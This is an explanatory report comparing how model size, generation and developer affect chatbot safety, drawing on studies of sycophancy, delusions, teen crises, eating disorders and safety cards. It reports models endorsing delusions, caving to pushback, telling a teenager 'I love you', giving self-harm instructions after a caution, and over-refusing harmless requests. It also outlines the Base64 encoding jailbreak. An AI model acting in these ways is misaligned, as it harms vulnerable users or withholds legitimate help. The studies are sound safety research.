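Models are also often socially sycophantic toward users who are in no distress. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 60 standard opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies. There were two messages for each of 30 decisions, such as how to split money between savings and shares, with the user leaning a different way in each. An LLM judge counted the arguments in each reply for and against the user's leaning.

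All 102 models gave more arguments in favour of the leaning than against it. The trend among models released since 2024 was not significant, at an estimated quarter of a percentage point per year. The set contains several sizes from the same developers, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Sol and Astra, but Conlon and Schwardmann plot the models by release date and do not compare sizes. Because every model had this mild slant, a company can't avoid it by choosing a different one, whatever its size.

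The slant may do less damage than it seems. In the main experiment, 1,500 people made ten decisions each, some after talking to a chatbot and some without one. Chatting brought the choices of opposite-leaning groups 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without a chat, whereas they would have moved apart if sycophancy had pushed people further in the direction they already favoured. The chatbot mostly supported the user, but it also supplied facts and a few counterarguments, and people used them. When the researchers told it to be more sycophantic, most of that benefit disappeared, but the groups were still no further apart than without a chat.

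These short conversations were about decisions with little at stake, but even one supportive reply could harm someone who believes their doctor is poisoning them. For the phone company, the experiment suggests that a chatbot slightly too positive about a customer's choice of handset is a small problem, and that the company should focus its testing on customers who are unwell or about to do something dangerous.

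### Why studies of size disagree

Four often-cited findings about model size and sycophancy can all be correct, even though they seem to conflict, because they concern different behaviours in different sets of models. Perez and colleagues (2022) found that sycophancy increased with size. A study of small models that interpret images found that it fell steeply as size increased. A comparison of nine open models found that the largest was the steadiest and that the rest varied widely. Josh Au Yeung, a neurologist who has tested chatbots on delusions, holds that size and sycophancy are unrelated.

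Perez and colleagues gave models a short biography of the user followed by a question of opinion, such as a political one, and counted how often the models picked the answer that such a person would like. To do this, a model has to infer the user's opinion, and larger models are better at that. Knowing more does little to prevent this kind of flattery, because a question of opinion has no correct answer. The models date from 2022, so the results are weak evidence about assistants whose developers have since trained them against sycophancy.

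Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) report the steep fall in *SycoPhantasy*. They asked six models to score how well a picture of a fantasy character matched a written description and to explain the score. They called a reply sycophantic if it gave a high score but mentioned few of the details that would justify one. The rate of sycophantic replies fell from 22.3% for a model with 450 million parameters to between 6% and 12% for models with 4 to 8 billion. The correlation between this rate and the logarithm of model size was −0.96, where −1 would be a perfect straight-line fall.

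No user in this test had an opinion or wanted anything, so it measured careless marking more than flattery. The correlation also depends heavily on one model. Without the 450-million-parameter model, the correlation for the remaining five is about −0.71, which could easily be chance with so few models. Two of those five have 7B parameters, but their rates were 10.5% and 6.0%. The six models also came from six different families.

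Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, tested whether a model's judgement changes when the user changes their tone. They wrote each situation in eight ways. One version was neutral, and in others the user sounded confident, distressed or eager for reassurance, or claimed that other people agreed. The material included requests for advice and posts by people whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong. Each reply was classified as sycophantic or not.

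Their sensitivity score is the share of pairs of wordings that led to different verdicts. Eight wordings make 28 pairs, so if *m* of the eight replies are sycophantic, the score for that situation is:

sensitivity = *m* × (8 − *m*) ÷ 28

A model that approves of the user in two of the eight versions scores 2 × 6 ÷ 28, or 0.43. A model that never approves scores 0, and so does a model that approves all eight times. A low score therefore means that the model is consistent, but it may be consistently sycophantic. Huang and colleagues found that some models sided with the user under nearly every wording of the requests for advice.

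Llama-3.3-70B was the least sensitive of the nine models tested, but it was also the only one larger than 14B, so its result could reflect its size or Meta's training. Models between 7B and 14B varied widely, which shows that size explains little within that range. The models were often more sycophantic when prompts asked for reassurance or expressed distress, so tests that use only neutral wording probably understate the problem.

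In *Shoggoths, Sycophancy, Psychosis, Oh My*, an interview with Clegg (2025), Au Yeung says that "bigger models are not necessarily less sycophantic". His team ran 16 simulated scenarios in which a delusion develops, and scored whether each model confirmed the delusion, enabled harm or offered help. Claude 4 did best on all three measures and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst. Au Yeung credits Anthropic's safety work for Claude's lead. His statement doesn't rule out that sycophancy rises or falls with size within a model family, since differences in training between developers could easily outweigh the effect of size.

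For a company choosing between two versions of one model, the most relevant evidence comes from tests involving delusions, in which researchers have put some flagships and their smaller versions through identical conversations. None of the four findings closely matches that choice.

### What happens when the user is deluded

In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI systems, published an evaluation of how models respond to people in a mental health crisis. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 77 model variants and 157 users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic. Eight developers had released the variants between May 2024 and July 2026. Automated judges looked for 14 behaviours, which Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Half of the behaviours have well-understood effects on people in crisis, and the other half are more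 exploratory.

The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Opus 4 had a rate in that higher range even though it was the largest version and Anthropic's flagship at the time, so a company still running an old flagship has a strong reason to replace it. These figures compare generations and don't show whether the smaller versions of the newest models are closer to 2% or 36%. Transluce has released the transcripts and the judges' results, so other researchers can now compare smaller and larger versions across far more models than any earlier test covered.

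The improvement contrasts with the flat trend Conlon and Schwardmann found over a similar period. Lawsuits and news reports have pushed developers to deal with delusions, but developers have had much less reason to stop a chatbot from being encouraging about someone's savings plan. A model can get much better at avoiding dangerous agreement without becoming any less agreeable in general.

The choice of simulated user can also change which model scores best. Spiral-Bench, a public benchmark by Sam Paech, uses a judge to score simulated conversations on nine kinds of behaviour. In *AI Craziness Notes*, Zvi describes its typical user as a would-be internet crackpot, whereas a test by Tim Hua simulated people with mental problems that could lead to psychosis or real danger. In an exchange Zvi quotes, Paech says GPT-4o beat Claude Sonnet 4 because Sonnet was too easily carried away by mystical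 stories. But Claude 4 came first in Au Yeung's scenarios. If changing the simulated user can change the ranking of models from different developers, it could also change how a flagship ranks against its smaller version.

Clean comparisons between sizes within one model line are rare in this field. The best set comes from *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), which used chat histories provided by 18 people who had suffered psychological harm while using chatbots. The researchers cut these into stretches of up to 20 messages. At each of the user's messages, they gave a model the conversation up to that point and collected its reply. They then discarded that reply and continued with what the original chatbot had written. Every model therefore faced the same 589 histories, which makes the test well suited to comparing sizes.

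The table shows how often replies contained each of four behaviours, out of the 16 that the researchers measured. High figures are bad in the first two columns and good in the last two.

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Claimed grand significance | Discouraged self-harm | Discouraged violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 6.7% | 70.0% | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.2% | 2.1% | 69.1% | 47.4% |
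| GPT-5.4 Nano | 4.0% | 3.2% | 63.4% | 32.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 33.3% | 37.4% | 14.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61.9% | 49.6% | 33.7% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8% | 54.5% | 25.4% | 10.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 47.7% | 45.3% | 20.6% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 19.4% | 24.5% | 14.0% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 10.5% | 5.7% | 3.6% |

Three of the five smaller versions endorsed delusions less than their flagship, and two endorsed them more. Moore and colleagues conclude that size does not reliably predict these behaviours. The mixed result doesn't seem to be due to luck in which conversations were chosen. When they combined four delusion-related behaviours, GPT-5.4 Mini beat GPT-5.4 by 4.4 points, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite beat Pro by 8.2, and the small Qwen model beat the large one by 16.0. In all three pairs, the smaller model still did better when the researchers removed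 any one participant.

Google's models show that a safety comparison between a smaller and a larger model may not hold for the next generation. In Gemini 2.5, the smaller model, Flash-Lite, endorsed delusions 12 points less often than the flagship, Pro. In Gemini 3.1, Flash-Lite did so 30 points more often than Pro, because Pro had improved and Flash-Lite had got worse. A company that chose Flash-Lite based on the 2.5 results and then upgraded to the 3.1 version would have ended up with a less safe chatbot.

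The last two columns are more consistent. All five smaller versions discouraged both self-harm and violence less often than their flagships. Some of these gaps are too small to mean anything, such as the single point between GPT-5.4 and Mini on self-harm. The self-harm conversations also came from only six people, and the violence ones from four. Among the Claude models, Haiku 4.5 discouraged both more often than the much larger Opus 4.7, though the two belong to different generations. Still, the pattern suggests a risk that a test of approval alone would miss. Qwen3.5-9B rarely told users that their delusions were true, but it also rarely tried to stop them from hurting themselves. A smaller version may flatter less because it engages less with what the user has said.

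The developer seems to matter more than the size. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest of OpenAI's three versions, endorsed delusions in 4.0% of replies, compared with 32.1% for Google's flagship Gemini 3.1 Pro. Moore and colleagues caution against comparing families because their release dates differ, and their judge was an OpenAI model, but neither alone would easily explain so large a gap. GPT-5.4 Mini's results show why one test isn't enough. It endorsed delusions least often here, but its reasoning gave way most often in *Talked Out of the Truth*.

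Most of the chatbot messages in the histories came from GPT-4o, so each model joined a conversation in which an assistant had already been agreeing with the user. The test shows whether a model can break that pattern, but not whether it would have started it. A company that moves customers to a cheaper model mid-conversation would create much the same situation.

When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages to the histories, the share of GPT-5.4's replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. That 11-point rise is larger than the gap between GPT-5.4 and Nano in the shorter conversations, which was less than 7 points. The researchers ran the longer histories only on GPT-5.4, so nobody knows yet whether longer conversations affect Mini and Nano more or less than GPT-5.4.

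## Tests in which the danger lies in the context

Harmful-context tests are harder than tests that use openly harmful requests, because the request itself shows little sign of danger. Suppose a teenager asks a chatbot for an excuse to get out of swimming lessons, five messages after mentioning fresh cuts on their arms. A good chatbot would connect the two and ask about the cuts. But it would not be useful if it treated every child who wants to skip swimming as an emergency.

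A model that recognises a danger when told to look for it can still miss it when answering a question. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini both to sort users' messages by type of crisis and to reply to them. When one user asked whether they could hurt themselves without feeling pain, GPT-4o-mini labelled the message as self-harm, but its reply confirmed that this was possible and listed several reasons, without asking why the user wanted to know. Mock and colleagues noticed a similar gap in SAFE-Teen, where the notes that some models write before replying often mentioned a warning sign without treating it as a risk.

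According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), six models tested by the firm mpathic generally handled explicit suicide risk better than ambiguous cases. For the test, mpathic had 50 clinicians design 300 role-played conversations, each 10 to 15 turns long. Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews technology for families, concluded in 2025 that chatbots' safety for teenagers fails in ongoing conversations, which is how teenagers use them.

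### How SAFE-Teen scores a conversation

Mock and colleagues published SAFE-Teen in November 2026. Twelve clinicians contributed to its 106 scenarios and 22 safety criteria. Fourteen of the criteria cover immediate harm, such as suicide, abuse and drug use. Six cover medical and therapeutic limits, such as not diagnosing the user, and two cover the user's relationship with the chatbot. Some criteria list things a chatbot must do and others list things it must not do, so it can fail by not asking an important question or by giving bad advice.

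The researchers ran each conversation up to a decisive point, copied it, and continued each copy with a different reply from the simulated teenager. When a chatbot suggested telling a parent, for example, the teenager agreed in one copy and declined in another. This produced 983 versions of the scenarios. The researchers ran them on 18 chatbot set-ups, with and without an extra instruction about teenagers, producing 32,555 conversations of up to 20 exchanges.

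Without the extra instruction, the chatbots failed 43.3% of the criteria that applied. GPT-6.1 Sol did best, at 14.0%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did worst, at 62.4%. These are worst-case figures, because a chatbot that handled eight versions of a scenario well and a ninth badly still failed the criterion. Mock and colleagues found much lower failure rates when they compared individual branches, at 19.9% when the teenager accepted an offer of help and 23.7% when the teenager declined.

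### What an instruction about teenagers changed

The extra instruction was a system prompt, which is text that a chatbot's operator places before every conversation. It gave the user's age as 13 to 17 and told the chatbot to put safety first, encourage support from trusted people, and avoid romance and emotional dependence. It also told the chatbot to direct teenagers in immediate danger to emergency or crisis services. With this prompt, the overall failure rate fell to 24.9%, and every chatbot improved.

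The largest improvements were in behaviour named in the prompt. Failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, and failures on romantic or sexual boundaries fell from 26% to 5%. But many replies became only partly acceptable. On emotional dependence, the share that fully met the criterion rose from about 4% to 18%, while the share that partly met it rose from 42% to 67%.

The prompt did far less for dangers that the chatbot had to detect on its own. The rate of missed signs of indirect suicide risk stayed at 52%, and the rate of failures to respond properly to recent self-harm stayed close to 75%. An operator can tell a chatbot exactly what to avoid, such as saying "I love you", but an instruction to put safety first doesn't specify that a remark about swimming lessons matters. The phone company has the same problem, because it can write general rules for its chatbot but can't say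 in advance which customer is at risk.

A commercial product for teenagers had similarly uneven results. OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026 and promised to notify parents about dangerous chats. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated that October, the product refused explicit sexual roleplay. But the testers received no alerts when they openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent. Alerts depend on the product around the model as well as the model, so this result is weak evidence of how well the model would have replied.

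### When the teenager keeps asking

For several criteria, the failure rate depended more on how the teenager reacted to the chatbot than on how much the teenager disclosed. In some branches, the chatbot set a limit, such as declining to give a diagnosis, and the teenager pushed back. Without the teen prompt, pushing back raised the failure rate by 11.9 percentage points on substance misuse, 11.8 on mental health diagnoses and 9.7 on medication advice. More than 80% of the chatbots got worse on these criteria. With the prompt, the rise was only 4.0 points on substance misuse but still 9.9 on mental health diagnoses.

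When the teenager declined outside help, failures on the emotional dependence criterion rose by 17.6 points, compared with 1.6 points when the chatbot had the teen prompt. A customer of the phone company might similarly brush off a question about how they are and repeat that they just want the line closed. A test that stops after the chatbot's first good question would miss how the chatbot responds to that.

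The failures all count equally, though some are more serious than others. In one conversation, a 13-year-old with a lump on their neck kept asking GPT-6.1 Sol what it was. The chatbot eventually said a swollen lymph node was the most likely explanation, but still advised seeing a doctor soon. That broke the rule against diagnosis, but many parents would be content with the advice. In another conversation, a 14-year-old who had talked to GPT-5.6 Luna every night for ten months begged it to say "I love you". It refused several times and then said it repeatedly.

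### Cheaper and stronger settings from the same developer

For some popular chatbots, Mock and colleagues chose settings meant to resemble the free version, since few people pay for a subscription. The paper doesn't identify these settings, but the five in the first column below are the most likely candidates, because they come first in its list of models and each has a stronger counterpart from the same developer. The overall rates combine the failures in the three risk areas. "Reasoning" refers to how much the model works through a problem in writing before it replies.

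| Probable free-tier setting | Stronger setting | Failures without teen prompt | Failures with teen prompt | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6.1 Sol | 24.4% v 14.0% | 17.0% v 9.9% | Tier, generation, reasoning |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 31.3% v 31.5% | 16.1% v 13.9% | Tier, reasoning |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini 4 Argon | 61.1% v 61.4% | 43.6% v 31.4% | Tier, generation, reasoning |
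| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.7 | 52.2% v 43.4% | 21.8% v 20.0% | Generation, reasoning |
| Muse Spark 1.3, minimal reasoning | Muse Spark 1.3, extra-high reasoning | 40.1% v 28.9% | 14.5% v 7.5% | Reasoning only |

None of these pairs varies size alone. In OpenAI's pair, which looks like the best evidence against cheaper models, Luna ran with reasoning switched off and Sol with it at the maximum, and Sol also belongs to a newer generation. Meta's Muse Spark is the same model in both columns, yet its failure rate differs by 11 points between reasoning settings. If reasoning helps OpenAI's models as much as Meta's, it could account for the whole ten-point gap between Luna and Sol.

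Anthropic's two models belong to the same generation and failed equally often without the prompt, even though Opus had the higher reasoning setting. But Claude Sonnet 5.5 was also the judge, so it graded its own replies. Mock and colleagues checked its judgements against clinicians' on 30 conversations, which is too few to rule out a mild bias towards its own replies.

Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon both ran with reasoning set to high, and without the prompt they failed 62.4% and 61.4% of the time. Paying for Argon, the stronger and newer model, would have lowered the failure rate by only one percentage point. GPT-5.6 Luna, which is cheaper than Argon and ran without reasoning, failed less than half as often.

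With the teen prompt, all five probable free-tier settings failed more often than their stronger counterparts. The gaps of about two points for Claude and Grok could be chance, but the 12-point gap between Gemini 3.6 Flash and Argon is too large to be. The two were level without the prompt, so the same instructions helped Argon much more. The older generation or lower reasoning setting of 3.6 Flash is a more likely explanation than its being a cheap model, because Gemini 3.8 Flash, also a cheap model, improved by 27 points, nearly as much as Argon's 30. A company that compares two models without its own system prompt could miss a gap that appears only with the prompt.

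The paired settings in SAFE-Teen differ in so many ways that the results neither confirm nor contradict the pattern in DelusionEval, where smaller versions discouraged self-harm less often than their flagships.

### Two small GPT models a year apart

Arnaiz-Rodriguez's audit in *JMIR Mental Health* compares two small OpenAI models of different generations, GPT-4o-mini (released in July 2024) and GPT-5-nano, the smallest GPT-5 model (released in August 2025). It also tested Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4 Fast. Each model replied three times to each of 2,044 messages from public mental health datasets, and a judge scored the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate).

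GPT-4o-mini sorted the messages and put 60.2% of them in the "no crisis" category, leaving about 800 that concerned a crisis. Each message came with no earlier conversation, so the audit can test whether a model notices a hint within a message, but not whether it connects a question to something the user said before.

Harmful replies were rare for both GPT models, at 0.26% for GPT-5-nano and 0.47% for GPT-4o-mini, or about 16 and 29 out of 6,132 replies each. In the abstract, Arnaiz-Rodriguez groups GPT-4o-mini with the models that had markedly higher rates of unsafe replies and praises DeepSeek-V3.2 for its very low rate. Yet DeepSeek's overall rate was 0.51%, slightly above GPT-4o-mini's. Grok 4 Fast was the clear outlier, at 2.79% overall and 17.5% on messages about self-harm. It often began with a brief caution and then gave the dangerous instructions anyway.

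GPT-4o-mini did worse on self-harm than its overall figure suggests, with 2.9% of replies harmful, whereas GPT-5-nano never exceeded 1.2% in any category. The models differed mainly in how often their replies were neither harmful nor much help, so a tester who counted only harmful replies would have found them fairly similar. About 27% of GPT-4o-mini's replies to suicidal messages received a middling score. Typically, it said that it was sorry the user felt this way but couldn't provide the help they needed, and suggested a professional. GPT-5-nano more often gave helpline numbers and simple techniques for getting through the moment.

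GPT-4o-mini also judged the replies, so it might have favoured its own. If it did, the effect was small, because its replies had the lowest average score of the five models, 4.55 compared with 4.94 for GPT-5-nano. Its scores were within one point of human raters' scores 84% of the time, while two human raters were within one point of each other 95% of the time.

The improvement from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5-nano reflects a change of generation, and OpenAI doesn't publish either model's size. The audit suggests that a company still using GPT-4o-mini in 2025 would have gained from moving to GPT-5-nano. It did not include the corresponding flagships, GPT-4o and GPT-5, so it doesn't show what a company would have lost by moving from GPT-5 to GPT-5-nano.

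### Dieting questions from people with eating disorders

Answering an ordinary question about weight loss can be dangerous if the user has an eating disorder. *Safer for Whom?* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on 97 real questions from an online eating-disorder forum. Many questions contained clues to an eating disorder, such as the forum's jargon for target weights, but the users often presented their goals as ordinary dieting. The researchers gave the models the questions both alone and with short invented biographies of the user.

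An LLM judge rated each reply for seven kinds of harm, such as encouraging disordered behaviour or helping to hide symptoms. A reply earned two points for low risk, one for medium and none for high, so its score was:

safety score = total points ÷ 14

A reply with low risk in five categories, medium in one and high in one would score 11 ÷ 14, or 79%. A model can therefore have a fairly high average even if some of its replies are dangerous in one category. The researchers left outright refusals out of the score, but these made up only 0.04% of replies.

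| Model | Parameters | Average safety score, with biographies |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 753B | 82.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31B | 79.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27B | 67.7% |

GLM-5.2 is about 25 times as large as Gemma but scored only three points higher. Gemma and Qwen differed by 12 points despite being nearly the same size. Wang and colleagues report that larger models were not consistently safer, and they decline to attribute the differences between models to size. The three models come from different families, so differences in training could explain the gaps. GLM also uses only part of its network for each token, so the difference in computation is smaller than the parameter counts suggest.

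The result is a reason not to choose a model by its parameter count, but it is only weak evidence that size doesn't matter. If GLM's developer put less effort into safety training than Google did for Gemma, GLM's size might be making up for that, and a smaller GLM could score much worse. If its developer put in more effort, size might contribute nothing. To tell which is true, the researchers would need to test a smaller GLM of the same generation, which they did not do.

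The information users revealed made a larger difference than the choice between GLM and Gemma. High-risk replies were about twice as common without a biography as with one. Biographies that explicitly mentioned an eating disorder raised scores by 10 to 14 points compared with the bare questions. Users with a low body mass index (BMI, a measure of weight relative to height) got safer answers than users with a high one, by about 15 points for GLM and Gemma and 25 for Qwen, the least safe of the three. The models' answers seem to reflect a stereotype of eating disorders as an illness of thin people.

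The absolute scores are probably too high. One clinician rated the replies to 30 of the questions and gave the same label as the judge 74% of the time. The judge was more lenient than the clinician in 18% of ratings and stricter in 7%. The comparison covered only one clinician, so it can't show whether the judge was more lenient with some models than with others.

### Failed requests behind a small model's lead

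Two studies of worried parents' questions used the same 300 questions but reached opposite conclusions about model size. *PediatricAnxietyBench* (Zolfaghari, 2025) found that a 70B Llama model gave significantly safer answers than an 8B one, and concluded that scale substantially influences safety. *Cross-Platform Evaluation of Large Language Model Safety in Pediatric Consultations* (Zolfaghari, 2026) found that two small models beat a 70B one, and called this a "scale paradox".

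In the later study, Mistral-7B averaged 10.39 out of 15, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 10.36 and Llama-3.3-70B averaged 9.70. The averages differed by roughly a fifth of the typical spread in scores (Cohen's d of about 0.22), which is by convention a small effect. The models also differ in more than size, since the two Llama models come from different releases and Mistral-7B belongs to a different family.

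Even this small lead probably isn't real. Of the 300 requests to the 70B model, 24 hit the hosting service's usage limit and got no reply, and Zolfaghari gave each of these a safety score of zero. The model's reported average of 9.70 therefore comes from 2,910 points, all earned on the other 276 requests. Its average over those 276 is 10.54, slightly higher than either small model's.

Other figures in the paper fit this explanation. The 70B model recommended seeing a professional in 274 of 300 cases, or 91.3%, compared with 98.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. But it gave only 276 replies, so its rate among actual replies was 99.3%. Its scores had a standard deviation of 3.17, more than twice that of the small models, but without the 24 zeros this falls to about 1.4, close to theirs. Zolfaghari reports that leaving out the failed requests did not change the main conclusions, but the published averages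 imply that it removes the small models' lead. Failed requests are a problem for a worried parent, but a company would fix them by buying more capacity, not by choosing a smaller model.

The scores are also weak evidence of whether a model recognised a dangerous situation. The scoring method searched for keywords, and a phrase such as "see a doctor" earned five of the 15 points. The system prompt told every model to recommend a paediatrician, so a model could earn those points by following instructions without considering the child's symptoms. Words such as "emergency" or "immediately" should have earned another two points, but none of the 900 attempts received those points. The prompt also told the models to send emergencies to hospital, so it seems more likely that the keyword search was faulty than that no attempt used such a word. A useful version of this test would check whether the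 model sent a child who was struggling to breathe to hospital and a child with a mild rash to an ordinary appointment.

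## Comparisons across many models and developers' own safety reports

Another way to look for an effect of size is to test dozens of models at once. This makes the luck of a single training run matter less, but the larger models often come from different developers and different years than the smaller ones. Developers' own safety reports largely avoid that problem because they give results for a flagship and its cheaper versions on the same tests, although the developer chooses those tests.

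### Attacks that need a clever victim

Phare is a benchmark from Giskard, a company that tests AI models. Giskard's *In-depth Analysis* uses it to compare more than 50 models from ten developers on bias, misinformation, harmful advice and resistance to jailbreaks, among other things. The larger models were generally safer.

The exception is the encoding jailbreak, in which an attacker writes a harmful request in a code and asks the model to decode it and answer. Base64, for example, turns a sentence into a string of letters and digits. Giskard attributes the exception to larger models being better at decoding. A small model that can't read the request can't comply with it, so it passes the test without refusing. A company shouldn't count on that protection, because the next small model from the same developer may be able to read the code.

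Giskard measured how closely safety follows two traits that tend to go with size. Release date accounted for 27% of the variation in safety scores (R² = 0.27), and ranking on LM Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two replies, accounted for 30% (R² = 0.30). The trend with size is probably about as loose. Models that reason before replying weren't significantly safer overall, but they were better at debunking false claims and avoiding harmful advice. Of the tests in Phare, those are the most similar to conversations with a customer who wants approval for a bad plan.

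### Seventy-two models in charge of a hospital robot

Nakao and Takemoto (2026) measured the effect of model size on safety in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*. They had each of 72 models control a simulated robot in a room with three patients, a nurse and a visitor. Each model received 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or give one patient another patient's medicine. It could refuse or reply with commands from a list of 11 robot skills. GPT-5.4 judged whether each response violated the American Medical Association's ethical principles. The violation rate averaged 54.4% across the models and ranged from 6.3% to 98.1%.

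Among the 46 open-weight models, which anyone can download, larger models tended to have fewer violations. The Spearman correlation, which compares the models' ranking by size with their ranking by violations, was −0.357. If size made no difference, chance would produce a correlation at least this strong about 1.5% of the time (p = 0.015). Newer models also tended to have fewer violations, and that correlation was stronger, at −0.463.

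Nakao and Takemoto also estimated the two effects together. A model one standard deviation larger, on a logarithmic scale, had a violation rate about 10.5 points lower, and a model one standard deviation newer had a rate about 13 points lower. The margins of error run from 5.5 to 15.4 points for size and from 8.5 to 17.6 for date, so the larger estimate for date could be due to chance.

The paper's evidence on the developer's influence is less clear. After accounting for size and release date, the researchers estimated no remaining difference between model families. But they note that Llama models had high violation rates even at 70B parameters, and suggest that a family's training matters more than size. The study can't fully separate the effects of developer and release date, because all its Llama models come from 2024, while its Qwen and Gemma models run up to 2026. Part of the apparent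 benefit of newer models may just be the absence of Llama. The estimate is also based on only four families.

The closed models had a median violation rate of 23.7%, compared with 72.8% for the open ones. The seven Claude models, which span three generations and include both the small Haiku and the flagship Opus, averaged 13.5%, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. The 17 Llama models averaged 80.7%. Choosing between these two developers therefore affected the violation rate far more than choosing among the Claude models.

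While preparing the study, Nakao and Takemoto made a small, unplanned comparison of two models from the same generation. They asked GPT-4.1 to write the harmful instructions, but for three of the nine categories, including physical abuse of patients, it still refused after five attempts. They then asked GPT-4.1 mini, which wrote the instructions for those categories. GPT-4.1 mini was arguably more useful here because the purpose was legitimate, but someone with a worse purpose could have sent the same request.

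The researchers also tested adding a reminder to be responsible to the models' prompts. Among the 17 models with violation rates above 80%, the average rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. With the reminder, MedGemma 4B, a small medical model from Google, went from refusing 7.0% of harmless instructions to refusing 96.3%.

### What an overall score leaves out

Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, launched a Safety Index in December 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines four public evaluations with one of the firm's own, which tests whether a model still refuses harmful requests under common jailbreak techniques. The score averages the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to refusals.

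Suppose refusals had twice the weight and gibberish didn't count as refusing. Of the three imaginary models from the attack success rate example, the careful one would score about 92 out of 100, the one that refuses everything 67, and the muddled one 54. A score based on refusals is therefore less likely than an attack success rate to overstate a small model's safety when its answers are incoherent.

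The index covers harms that nearly everyone condemns, such as help with cyberattacks, weapons or self-harm. Artificial Analysis has left sycophancy, bias and privacy for later versions. A flagship model and its smaller version could therefore get the same score but respond very differently to the phone company's customer who wants their line closed on Friday.

A gap in scores could also come from safety classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and replies, instead of from the models themselves. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open models without these classifiers. Developers also don't always give every version of a model the same ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a new classifier that reads a model's internal activity and can stop an unsafe answer midway. OpenAI lists it for the flagship, Sol, and the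 mid-priced Terra, but not for Luna, the cheapest version. The difference makes sense because the more capable models pose greater risks in fields such as hacking.

In other overall scores, smaller models come close to larger ones from the same family. On the index in EuroSafeAI's *Research Output*, which draws on the requirements of the EU's AI Act, GPT-5.4 scores 75 out of 100 and GPT-5.4 Mini scores 74. Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 73 and the cheaper Flash-Lite 71, while DeepSeek V4 Flash scores 71 and V4 Pro 70. Each total matches the average of three component scores, and GPT-5.4 and Mini both score 100 on one component, which leaves less room for their totals to differ.

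The security company F5 ranks some smaller Claude models above a larger one. In its *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 has a security score of 97.62 and the older, smaller Haiku 4.5 has 97.40, compared with 94.68 for Opus 5. The gap of nearly three points is a poor reason to choose one model over another, because the overall score doesn't show which failures lowered it.

### OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6

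OpenAI's GPT-5.6 documents allow a comparison of three model sizes from one generation. OpenAI describes two of the models, Terra and Luna, as smaller than the third, Sol. In July 2026, it tested all three on conversations modelled on difficult cases from real use, including many that earlier models had handled badly. In August, it released new versions of Sol and Luna for ChatGPT, and *GPT-5.6* (2026) gives their results at the lowest reasoning setting. The table shows the percentage of replies that did not break OpenAI's content policies, with its production filters switched off.

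| Category | Sol, July | Terra, July | Luna, July | Sol, August | Luna, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 93.4% | 95.2% | 94.0% | 95.9% | 95.7% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.3% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Extremism | 96.2% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 90.6% | 92.5% |
| Hate | 98.2% | 100% | 100% | 98.2% | 96.5% |
| Self-harm | 94.5% | 96.2% | 95.4% | 93.4% | 93.2% |
| Gore | 70.8% | 60.0% | 58.5% | 76.5% | 86.5% |
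| Sexual content | 94.8% | 96.6% | 94.4% | 91.4% | 97.4% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 97.3% | 97.4% | 97.4% | 92.2% | 96.6% |

In July, Terra beat the flagship, Sol, in seven of the eight categories, and Luna beat it in six. Some of these leads may come from a difference of one conversation. For example, the July extremism scores match what a set of 53 conversations would produce if Sol failed two and Terra and Luna failed one each. On gore, which had the largest gap, Luna was 12 points behind Sol in July and 10 points ahead in August, so even a gap that large may not last past the next update.

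OpenAI also ran long simulated conversations with users who raised self-harm. Sol's replies complied with policy 90.1% of the time and Luna's 91.1%. The model they replaced, GPT-5.5 Instant, scored 85.2% after its May update and 96.7% after its June update. Those two updates, a month apart, differed by more than 11 points, while the two model sizes, Sol and Luna, differed by one. OpenAI calls Sol's drop from the June figure statistically significant, but it saw no increase in bad replies about self-harm in trials with real users.

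A newer model can also do worse in other categories. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) shows that GPT-5.5 Instant at launch scored lower than GPT-5.3 Instant on gore (70.3% vs. 86.7%) and sexual content (80.6% vs. 85.7%).

Luna fell further behind on tasks that demand skill. On HealthBench Professional, which grades answers for clinicians, the August version of Sol scored 54.0 and Luna 44.1. Another test measured how often a model avoided overwriting a user's changes while doing a job on a computer. In July, the rates were 83% for Sol, 81% for Terra and 73% for Luna. If the phone company lets its chatbot edit customers' accounts, the ten-point gap between Sol and Luna on this second test is more relevant than any result in the table above.

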